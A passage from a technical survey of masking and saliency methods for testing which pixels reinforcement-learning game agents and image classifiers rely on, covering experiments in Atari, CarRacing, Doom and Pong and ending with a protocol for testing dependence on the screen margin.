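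Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, masked pictures during training in six Atari games, with the score displays turned off so that the networks couldn't rely on them. Using recordings of people playing, they trained a network to select the parts of each picture that best predicted the player's next action. They trained new agents on only those parts, which made up about 16% of the encoded picture on average. On a scale where random play is 0 and an agent with the full view is 1, these agents averaged 1.10. The difference from 1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.238), so the agents played about as well with the selected parts as with the whole picture.

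Agents trained on the other 84% did worse in most of the games and barely learned Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they did about as well as agents with the full view, so the selected parts were sufficient but not necessary in that game.

Masks that change from frame to frame can leak information about the pixels they hide. The network that chose the 16% processed the whole picture first, so its choice could pass on information from the parts it then hid, as Krauss and Yairi themselves point out. A mask that always covers the same strip or corner avoids this problem.

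### Controls

Hiding any large part of the picture may disturb an agent, regardless of what that part shows. A researcher who masks the margin should therefore also mask equal areas elsewhere, preferably in several places, since a patch in the middle may cover the character itself. As a control of this kind, Krauss and Yairi trained agents with a mask that also kept 16% of the picture, but kept the parts where people were likely to look. Those agents did poorly in every game, so the size of the mask alone does not explain the good results.

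Using several fills guards against mistaking an effect of the fill for an effect of the missing pixels. If the agent's score collapses when a black patch replaces the timer but not when a frozen "00" does, the black patch probably caused the collapse.

Researchers also need several training runs with different random seeds. Policies A and B are equally good on the training level, so two runs of the same algorithm could produce one of each. A masking experiment on a single run shows what that agent does but provides little evidence about the training method. Krauss and Yairi trained three agents for each condition, which is a common number but a small one for measuring a difference that varies from game to game.

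### Hint pixels at the top of the frame

A method for finding which pixels an agent uses should first pass a test where the answer is known. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built such a test in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by adding a cue at the edge of the picture.

Their saliency maps come from many small masking experiments. The fill is a blurred copy of the same frame, and the mask is a soft round spot centred on the pixel (i, j). For each spot they computed

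S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖².

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the spot blurred in the latest frame only. The function π_u gives the raw action scores, which the network then converts into probabilities. If blurring a spot changes the raw scores from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1), the squared changes add up to 2, and S is half of that, or 1. A similar formula uses the network's value estimate in place of the action scores.

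The researchers placed a spot at every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 spots on a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They preferred blur to a grey square because a square adds its own colour and edges. Blurring the ball in Pong leaves it on the screen but makes its position less certain.

For the test, the researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in three Atari games. The pixels' brightness pattern showed which action a strong expert agent rated best. The overfit agents learned to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps did show a clear difference in all three games, because the overfit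 agents responded strongly to the hint pixels.

Thirty-one students watched videos of a control agent and an overfit agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. They had to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

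Without the maps, about two thirds of the students thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball. With the maps, the same share named the hint pixels. The improvement may partly come from seeing the videos twice, since everyone saw the maps second.

The test shows that the method can detect a strong cue at the margin. The gamepad pictures that Magne and colleagues masked in their training videos would have been a similar but unintended cue. But hint pixels reveal the whole answer, which a score or timer rarely does, so the method might still miss a weaker cue. The maps show that the overfit agents used the hints, but not how badly they would have played without them. In some frames these agents also responded to the ball.

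Earlier frames can also provide redundant information. Greydanus and colleagues examined a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games. Blurring the ball as it approached made little difference to the agent's action scores. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a practised series of moves. That may be right, but the blur affected only the latest frame, and the agent could have worked out the ball's position from its memory of earlier ones, much as policy C falls back on the timer. When the researchers weakened the contents of the memory by 1%, the agent's choices changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Masking the ball in every frame for a second or two would better test whether the agent needs to see it.

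### Searching for sufficient pixels

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that deals with redundant cues directly. It looks for a sufficient input subset, which is a small set of inputs that leads the network to the same decision when everything else is masked. Let f be the network's confidence in its decision and τ a threshold, such as 0.8. The search has three steps:

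1. Mask the input whose removal lowers f the least. Repeat with the remaining inputs until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Starting from a fully masked picture, restore the inputs in reverse order until f reaches τ. The restored inputs are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and repeat the first two steps on the rest. Stop when the rest can no longer bring f up to τ.

Suppose the search can mask three regions when policy C reaches the first pit: the pit, the timer and the sky. Suppose also that the policy's probability of jumping is 0.95 with the pit in view, 0.90 with the pit masked and the timer in view, and 0.02 with both masked. Masking the sky and then the timer doesn't lower the probability, so the search masks the pit last. Restoring the pit alone gives 0.95, so the pit is the first subset. The search then keeps the pit masked and repeats the process with the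 timer and the sky, which together give 0.90. It masks the sky first again, and the timer alone still gives 0.90, so the timer is the second subset. The sky alone gives 0.02, so the search ends. It has found both cues, whereas masking each region on its own found neither. If a policy needed both cues together, the search would return them as one subset.

The drawback is that finding one subset takes about 25 million evaluations of the network for an Atari observation of 84 by 84 pixels. Searching over a few dozen patches instead would take far fewer.

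In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers rather than game agents. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, they masked all but the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, which left about 50 pixels per image. The networks classified these masked images almost as accurately as the full ones, while people named the right category only 19% of the time.

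| What the network saw | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Best 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The last row is the equal-area control, and guessing would give 10%. On average, the networks were slightly more confident in their predictions from the selected pixels than from the full images.

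The selected pixels also depended on the training run. One ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of its own pixel subsets correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data with a different random seed, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. This is a good reason to test several seeds.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the team used a faster version of the search that masks 100 pixels at a time. For the Inception v3 network, about 9% of an image's pixels were enough on average to keep its confidence at 90% or more. Across a sample of 1,000 images, these pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is often near the centre. The network could recognise a traffic light from patches of sky and a panda from bamboo.

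An image can contain many sufficient subsets of pixels, and the search method affects which one is found. In one CIFAR-10 network, a cluster of pixels along the bottom border came from the way the search broke ties, and it disappeared when the researchers broke ties at random. The faster search also found subsets near the edges of CIFAR-10 images where the original search had not. All of these subsets were sufficient. The border pattern in ImageNet therefore shows that border pixels can be enough for a decision, but it doesn't show that the network normally relies on them.

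Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks reached nearly full accuracy, which Carter and colleagues took as evidence that the pixels contain real patterns that generalise to new images. The leak that affected the Atari masks may explain part of this accuracy. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, higher than the 92.5% that ResNet20 reached with full images and close to ResNet18's own accuracy, so the choice of pixels probably conveyed some of ResNet18's answers. On ImageNet, networks trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for the selected 10%, so much of the information in a photograph is available almost anywhere in it.

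### Learned masks for game agents

Researchers can train a second network to produce masks instead of searching for them frame by frame. Zuo, Khan and colleagues did this for game agents in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), with a system called VisionMask. The agent stays frozen, and for each possible action VisionMask outputs a mask with values between 0 and 1, where 1 means "keep this pixel". VisionMask is trained so that the kept pixels lead the agent to choose that action, while the pixels outside the mask lead it to give all actions nearly equal probabilities. A penalty on the mask's area stops VisionMask from keeping every pixel.

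VisionMask's training combines a sufficiency test with a demanding form of necessity test. Policy C shows why the necessity test is useful. A mask that kept only the pit would be sufficient, but the agent would still jump in response to the timer outside the mask, so training would lead VisionMask to include the timer too.

The researchers tested the system on recorded frames from six environments, including Super Mario Bros., Doom and a driving simulator. When the agents saw only the kept pixels, they chose the same action as with the full frame in 88% to 99.6% of cases. The researchers also made masks from the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues, which preserved the action in 75% of frames in Doom and 17% in Super Mario Bros. This comparison is a little unfair, because the Greydanus method blurs one spot at a time to measure its effect and was not designed to find a set of pixels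 that is sufficient on its own.

Two further scores turn the tests into a gradual process. Insertion adds pixels to an empty picture, most important first, and tracks the probability of the agent's original action. Deletion removes them from the full picture in the same order. A good mask has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask on Super Mario with four different fills:

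| Fill | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5% | 20.4% |
| Average colour | 97.6% | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9% | 25.0% |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7% | 16.8% |

Filling the masked pixels with background gave the best results on the insertion test, while filling them with black did best on the deletion test, so the choice of fill can change which mask looks better even for the same agent.

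Researchers can also use the masks to find ideas for further experiments. In one frame of Super Mario, VisionMask highlighted a Piranha Plant, and when the researchers removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead of moving left. In Seaquest, it highlighted the oxygen bar, which is an overlay, and a shark behind the submarine. Removing the shark stopped the agent from firing. The team did not report what happened without the oxygen bar, which would have been a more interesting result for studying the edge of the view.

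### Masking strips along the border

No published experiment appears to hide strips of increasing width along the border and compare the results across many first-person or side-scrolling games. The procedure would be simple, but the size of the strips needs care. On a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, a strip w pixels wide around all four sides covers 4w(84 − w) pixels:

| Width of strip | Share of the picture hidden | Central square of about equal area |
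|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 18% | 36 × 36 |
| 8 pixels | 34% | 49 × 49 |
| 12 pixels | 49% | 59 × 59 |

Masking a 12-pixel strip around the edge hides half the picture, so a large drop in performance would mean little without a control that masks an equal area elsewhere. Masking each side separately would also help, because in a side-scrolling game the top may show the score while the right side shows what is coming.

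The closest experiment in a first-person game is probably *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (Sobh and Darwish, 2018). It trained agents to play Doom from two small pictures at each step, one showing the whole view at low resolution and the other showing only the centre in more detail. After training, it replaced one or both pictures with black. In the shooting task, the agent had to line up with a monster somewhere along the opposite wall and shoot it. In the health task, it had to find medical kits scattered around a room with a harmful floor. The table gives the agent's score, where 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is a fully trained agent with both pictures.

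| Pictures available | Shooting | Collecting medical kits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Whole view only | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Centre only | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Blacking out the whole view hurt the agent's performance more than blacking out only the centre, especially when it had to find things around the room. Only the whole view includes the margin, so this result is consistent with the agent needing the margin. But blacking out the whole view also removes a second, coarser picture of the centre, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the margin.

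Other researchers have restricted the view during training. In *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022), agents saw only part of the screen at a time and had to move their field of view. Their scores generally fell a lot, and in BeamRider and Qbert they scored no better than random play. In Qbert, the character has to step on every block of a pyramid, and near the end of a stage the last blocks were always out of view.

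In some games, a narrower view is a reasonable choice. The agent in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) received only the central 52% of the screen, which gave it more detail around the crosshair. The crop also removed display elements that only spectators see. The designers tried giving the network some extra information as numbers, but found this wasn't critical to performance.

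Even a very coarse view of the surroundings can help. *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor* (2023) describes Breakout agents that saw a movable patch of the screen against a blank background. Replacing the background with a 5 by 5 version of the whole screen added at most 16 visible pixels, and the agents learned faster. They had usually kept the patch on the lower half of the screen, near the paddle, and the extra pixels showed them roughly where the remaining bricks were.

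## When does a masking experiment give the wrong answer?

A mask hides some pixels and puts others in their place. If the agent then plays badly, either change could be the cause.

### Black bars in CarRacing

The side-bar test in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* shows how hard it can be to interpret a masking experiment. In CarRacing, a car earns points for each new piece of a randomly generated track it reaches. The test added black bars at the sides that covered 15% of the picture. Separate tests slightly changed the colours of the road and grass, or added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. The agents were not retrained for any of these tests. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 100 episodes.

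| Agent | Unmodified | Side bars | Changed colours | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention agent | 914 ± 15 | 900 ± 35 | 866 ± 112 | 898 ± 53 |
| World Models | 901 ± 37 | 166 ± 137 | 655 ± 353 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 675 ± 254 | 442 ± 362 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 615 ± 217 | 505 ± 464 | 855 ± 172 |

The bars hid the same pixels from all four agents, but the losses ranged from 2% for the attention agent to 82% for World Models. In the World Models agent, one network first learned to compress and rebuild frames from random driving, and a small controller then learned to drive from the compressed frames. The genetic-algorithm agent has the same architecture, but all its parts evolved together for a high score, and it lost only 21%. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lost 29%.

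The researchers suggest that a network trained to rebuild pictures stores whatever fills the picture, even if it doesn't matter for driving. The bars would then have garbled the description that the controller received. If so, most of the 82% has little to do with what the bars covered. Results from DoomTakeCover, a game about dodging fireballs, support this. A World Models agent's score there fell from 959 to 243 with higher walls, 218 with a new floor texture, and 240 with a block of text near the top of the picture. Three such different changes probably didn't each remove an equally important cue.

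The results for the genetic algorithm and PPO are harder to interpret. Changing the colours hid nothing, but it lowered their scores by 49% and 42%, more than the bars did. So losses as large as those from the bars can occur even when no information is hidden. However, the red blob was also unfamiliar, and it barely affected these agents. They may have used something at the sides, such as an approaching bend, or the large black strips may have disturbed them more than the small blob did. Testing the agents with bars filled with grass, or with black bars of the same size elsewhere, would help decide between these explanations.

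The attention agent's design helps to explain why the bars hardly affected it. It shrinks the picture to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, which then vote on which patches matter. The votes form a table

A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √d),

where each row of X holds the pixels of one patch, d is the number of values in that row, and W_k and W_q are learned matrices. The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so every patch distributes one vote. A patch's importance is the sum of its column. The agent passes the positions of the ten most important patches to a network of 16 neurons, which controls the car. Plain patches receive almost no votes, so the inside of a black bar is unlikely to win any of the ten places.

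The score of 900 is good evidence that this agent can drive without the outer 15% of the picture. A score that stays high is easier to interpret than one that falls, because an unfamiliar fill would normally make the game harder. But the agent scored −58 when the researchers replaced the grass with random noise, because the noise patches attracted the votes. Noise in the side bars might also have ruined its driving, although the researchers did not try this.

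In DoomTakeCover, several of the agent's chosen patches lay on the status panel, but none of the changes covered the panel. The suggestion that the agent uses it as a fixed point for judging distance is therefore still untested.

### Missing information and false information

Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in photographs and gave them to the image-recognition network ResNet-50. Its answers drifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look a bit like a photograph full of black squares. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the photograph was hidden, the answers were mostly unrelated to what was still visible, and an 8-pixel strip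 around an Atari frame hides more than a quarter of the frame.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a network stopped detecting a brain tumour after they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. Following earlier work, they measure the bias by comparing how often a network gives each answer with and without random masks. The same formula works for an agent's actions:

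bias = Σ p_masked(a) · ln(p_masked(a) / p_clean(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions and p is the share of frames on which the agent chooses action a. If an agent runs on 80% of normal frames and jumps on 20%, but does each on half of the masked frames, the bias is 0.22. It would be 0 if the shares had stayed the same. Not all of a shift has to be bias, because an agent that can't see the pits has good reason to act differently.

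*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which inserts false information. The made-up level from the last section has pits at steps 5 and 12. Suppose that policy D jumps whenever it sees a pit or the timer reads 5 or 12. With a black patch over the timer, D still succeeds in every run because it sees the pits. With the timer frozen at 5, it jumps immediately and fails. Freezing the timer therefore shows that D uses it, even though the black patch shows that D can succeed without it.

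Li and Janson address this by finding the constant fill that does the least damage. No constant carries information about the current input, so if another constant does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested this on internal components of GPT-2-small, a language model. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the loss that zeros caused, and 33% of the loss that the component's average value caused. These figures may not carry over to pixels, but they are a reason not to assume that black or an average frame is neutral. For a game timer, researchers could try many still pictures of it and keep the least harmful, though Policy A, which follows only the timer, would fail with all of them.

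Other remedies change the network. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that when a mask changes a trained network's answer, the mask is the cause. But they object that the reaction to an unfamiliar input depends heavily on the network's design and random starting weights, whereas people expect the experiment to show what the network learned from its data. They therefore added masked copies of the inputs during training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. Jain and colleagues found that training with random masks also made ResNet-50 much more stable.

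If a game agent often trains without its timer, the training encourages it to learn about the pits, so it may end up with a different policy from the one the researchers wanted to study. This solution also comes too late for an agent that has already finished training.

Some networks don't need a fill. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out, which removed most of the bias without retraining. Researchers could do something similar with the CarRacing attention agent by excluding the patches at the margin from the vote.

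Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output. They replace the raw scores z with Wz + b, and choose W and b so that the decisions on masked inputs match the decisions on full ones as closely as possible. For an agent with 18 actions, W and b have only 342 entries in total. On medical images, text and tables, the correction often worked as well as retraining, which suggests that much of the bias is a fairly simple shift in the output. But for an agent, the correction could also hide a real loss of information. If the agent nearly always runs, the correction can recover most of its decisions by favouring "run", whatever the mask hides.

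### What retraining measures

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach to unfamiliar fills, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR masks the chosen pixels in all the training and test images, trains new networks on the masked images and measures their accuracy. To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on normal photographs got only 0.5% of the masked ones right. New networks trained on masked photographs got 63.5% right, compared with 76.7% for networks trained and tested on full photographs. The masked photographs therefore still held enough information for a fairly good result, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy happened because it couldn't cope with masked images.

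But the new networks are not the original network, as Hooker and colleagues point out. Their accuracy shows how much information the remaining pixels contain, not which pixels the original network used. In the made-up level, new agents could learn to succeed every time with either the timer or the pits hidden, so the results would be the same whichever one the original agent followed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ROAR result can improve even when the choice of pixels no longer carries any information about the original network. In their example, an image has two pixels, and the correct answer depends only on the first. One method removes whichever pixel the network supposedly uses. Another always removes the first pixel, regardless of the network, and scores better in ROAR because it always removes the pixel that determines the answer.

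Their experiments also show that the shape of a mask matters. They trained networks on bird photographs from the CUB-200 collection after removing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
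| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A masking experiment that hides a strip along the border would make the border look more important than it is if the control hid the same number of scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in from their surroundings, while a solid block can hide a whole bird. The strip is a solid block, so hiding it removes much more information than the scattered control does. The control needs to match the strip in shape as well as area.

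### The displayed score in Amidar

Making saliency maps takes much less work than playing hundreds of masked episodes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested how far the maps can be trusted in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned which move to make at each score, just as a Sonic agent can learn which move to make at each time on a timer.

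To test this, the researchers used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets them change the internal state of the game. They altered the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it at every step

The researchers sampled 50 runs and followed the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's rewards by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as in normal play. For the saliency method shown in the main results, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

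This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary game agent uses an overlay, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. The saliency map highlighted the right place but gave almost no indication of how much each change would harm play. The experiment doesn't show that the agent had memorised a move for each score. All four changes replaced the score with false values, so the harm could come from the false values misleading the agent as well as from the loss of the true score.

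In two of the paper's cases, the saliency map suggested the wrong explanation. In Breakout, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent were aiming for it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, but moving them closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

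Researchers often skip this kind of test. The same paper found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One of the untested claims was that a DQN agent in Breakout relied on the score display. The second screen of bricks looks the same as the first except for the score, so an agent that relied on the score might not recognise the second screen. The researchers who made the claim suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not do so.

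*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps mainly as an exploratory tool in this field. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports that maps made by altering the image depend on the researcher's settings, so two people can get different maps from the same agent.

Changing the state of the game, as in Amidar, has an advantage over painting on the picture, because the game draws the new frame itself and the result looks normal. But it can change more than the researcher intended. For example, moving a game's clock forward may also end the level sooner, and the agent's score would then fall even if the agent never used the clock. Researchers can avoid this by changing only the displayed time.

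### When the output changes but the play does not

A mask can also change a network's output a lot without making much difference to the result. For example, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* trained networks to predict the reward from the latest frames of expert play. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead.

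When the researchers removed the score from the picture, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became very noisy. This suggests that the Seaquest model would be less useful for training an agent without the score. To test this, they trained policies on the predicted rewards and, for comparison, on the true ones. The table gives the true return of each policy.

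| Game and reward used in training | Score displayed | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, learned reward | 712.0 | 540.0 | −24% |
| Breakout, learned reward | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest, true reward | 1,746.0 | 934.0 | −47% |
| Breakout, true reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |

The Seaquest model still trained a reasonable policy, and the return fell by a smaller share than in Breakout, where the predictions had not changed. Returns also fell when policies were trained on the true reward, which didn't involve the learned models, possibly because the policies themselves used the displayed score. But the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs, so the differences could also be partly due to chance.

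A simpler experiment in the same paper helps explain how a disturbed reward model can still be useful. In a small grid, the agent had to reach a goal block, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. The reward model learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. In a new grid with two goals, one always remained visible, so the model gave the agent about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still earned the highest reward, and the agents learned to do this almost as well as with the true reward. The same model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because it would reward the agent for touching that object.

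Masking experiments on policies can also give the wrong answer if they measure changes in the raw action scores, as Greydanus and colleagues did. Suppose that a mask changes the scores for three actions from (2, 0, 1) to (12, 10, 11). Their formula gives a saliency of 150, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A change from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) gives a saliency of only 0.0001, but it reverses the choice of an agent that always takes the action with the highest score.

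*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) recommends separating an input's effects on the agent's actions, on the return and on the agent's prediction of the return. The same researchers' 2023 paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, gives an example in which north is the best move everywhere. Hiding the agent's coordinates changes its prediction of the return, but it still goes north and receives a return of 8. Similarly, masking a game's score could change an agent's prediction of its future points without changing its moves.

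### An agent that looks only at noise

The CarRacing attention agent also shows why asking where an agent is looking can be misleading. After the original agent failed on a background of random noise, the researchers trained a new one on that background. All ten of its chosen patches fell on the noise rather than the road, but it still scored 577 on average.

The agent receives the positions of the chosen patches. The road is the part of the picture without noise, so it appears as a gap between them. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) suggests that the agent estimates where the lane is from the number of patches on the left and right of the screen. More patches should outline the gap more precisely, and the scores fit this explanation, rising from 452 with five patches to 577 with ten and 660 with twenty.

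If someone covered the road with noise, the gap would disappear and this agent would probably lose its way, even though a map of its attention would suggest that it ignores the road. Similarly, a game-playing agent's attention to the edge of its view might depend on something in the middle. Researchers can check by moving the object in the middle and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

### Drift and chance in live play

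In live play, one changed action can take the agent into a situation it rarely met in training, and its later mistakes may come from that unfamiliar situation as much as from the mask. In the Amidar experiment, if the agent died before step 1,000, the researchers carried its last reward forward, so one early mistake could affect the comparison for hundreds of steps.

Starting from saved positions helps separate the two causes. Researchers can load a position just before a pit, mask the timer for a few steps and check whether the agent still jumps.

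Scores vary by chance even without a mask, because many agents sample their actions from the policy's probabilities. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten random seeds each, and recorded 100 games per trained agent. In Breakout, one algorithm's scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q\*bert, individual agents' scores clustered around two values. The overall average of 2,425 fell between them and was among the least common scores.

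These figures give a rough estimate of how many games a masking experiment needs. The Breakout average was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation between games is about 100 points. If a mask lowers the average by 20%, or 42 points, researchers need about 100 games with the mask and 100 without it for the drop to be three standard errors. For a 10% drop, they need about 400 of each. With ten games of each, the 20% drop would be smaller than one standard error.

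Running more games with one trained agent is not a substitute for training more agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a typical current procedure, in which three trained agents play 30 games each. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action, which makes it harder to succeed with a memorised sequence of actions.

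That paper summarises the scores by their interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of unusual games, but it can hide the damage from a mask. Suppose an agent always scores 100 without a mask. With the mask, it scores 0 in a fifth of its games and 100 in the others. The ordinary average falls to 80, but the interquartile mean is still 100 because it leaves out all the failures. Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of scores.

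### A protocol for testing the margin

A convincing test of the claim "this agent depends on the margin" could go as follows:

1. **State the claim so that an experiment could disprove it.** *Exploratory Not Explanatory* suggests naming the salient feature, what the agent has learned from it and the behaviour that results. For example: "The timer is salient because the agent has learned when each pit arrives, so it will jump too early if the timer runs fast."
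2. **Mask the margin on recorded frames.** Measure the change in the action probabilities, which shows whether the agent uses the margin at all.
3. **Mask it in live play with several fills.** Include at least one that the game could have drawn, such as a frozen timer or plain grass. Find the least harmful fill in one set of episodes and measure the loss in a new set, because the fill that looks best among several may just have been lucky.
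4. **Mask other parts of the picture in the same way.** On a frame 84 pixels wide, a vertical strip of 8 pixels fits into eight separate positions between the strips at the two edges.
5. **Make the margin disagree with the scene.** Display a timer that is a few seconds fast, for example, and check whether the agent follows the timer or the pits.
6. **Repeat the tests on several independently trained agents.** Play at least 100 episodes per agent and condition, and more if the expected loss is small. Publish all the scores.

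The claim is well supported if masking the margin substantially lowers the agents' return even with the least harmful fill, and lowers it more than masking most other strips does. Masking strips that cover the player's own character may lower return even more, but that wouldn't count against the claim. If only one fill lowers return, the agents are probably reacting to that fill. If masking the margin has little effect but the agents follow the fast timer, they use the margin without depending on it.

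## Does relying on the edge show that an agent does not understand the game?

A good masking experiment can show that an agent relies on the edge of its view, but not whether it understands the game. A skilled human player also watches the edge of the screen when enemies come from there. The argument that the agents don't understand their games rests on examples where they followed one cue and failed, although they could see everything they needed.

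### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Researchers discovered the shortcut in Pong by building agents whose decisions people can read. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* calls these agents SCoBots. They receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as distances and speeds, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, and because the ball flickers, the paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

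To test whether agents that work from pixels do the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. The pixel-based PPO agents had averaged 16.4 in normal Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A DQN agent that easily beat the opponent in the normal game could no longer return the ball, even though its saliency map had marked the ball as well as both paddles.

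Part of the collapse could be a reaction to the unfamiliar sight of a game with no visible opponent. A second test avoids most of this problem by drawing every object as usual but keeping the opponent still from the time it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The opponent's height then shows where the ball started its flight instead of where it is now. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, this change lowered DQN's score from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. The motionless paddle gives the agent false information, much as a frozen timer does, so this test alone shows only that the agents use the paddle. The two tests together are strong evidence that the agents depend on it.

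An agent can score highly using only the ball and its own paddle. In the SCoBots experiments, new agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list. The new agents could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to catch. An agent that can't return a ball in plain view has no representation of the ball that reliably guides its paddle, whatever else its network may encode.

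### Easier games and lower scores

Pong could be an exception. The 2025 study looked for similar failures across many Atari games, using a collection of modified games called HackAtari. Most earlier tests of this kind made games harder. A drop in score on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because even an agent that understood the original might not cope with the extra difficulty. The study therefore focused on simplifications, defined as changes that leave people's scores the same or raise them.

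HackAtari has more than 224 variations of 33 games, which it produces by changing values in the game's memory while the game runs. In the Pong variation with a motionless opponent, it checks the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, it overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value.

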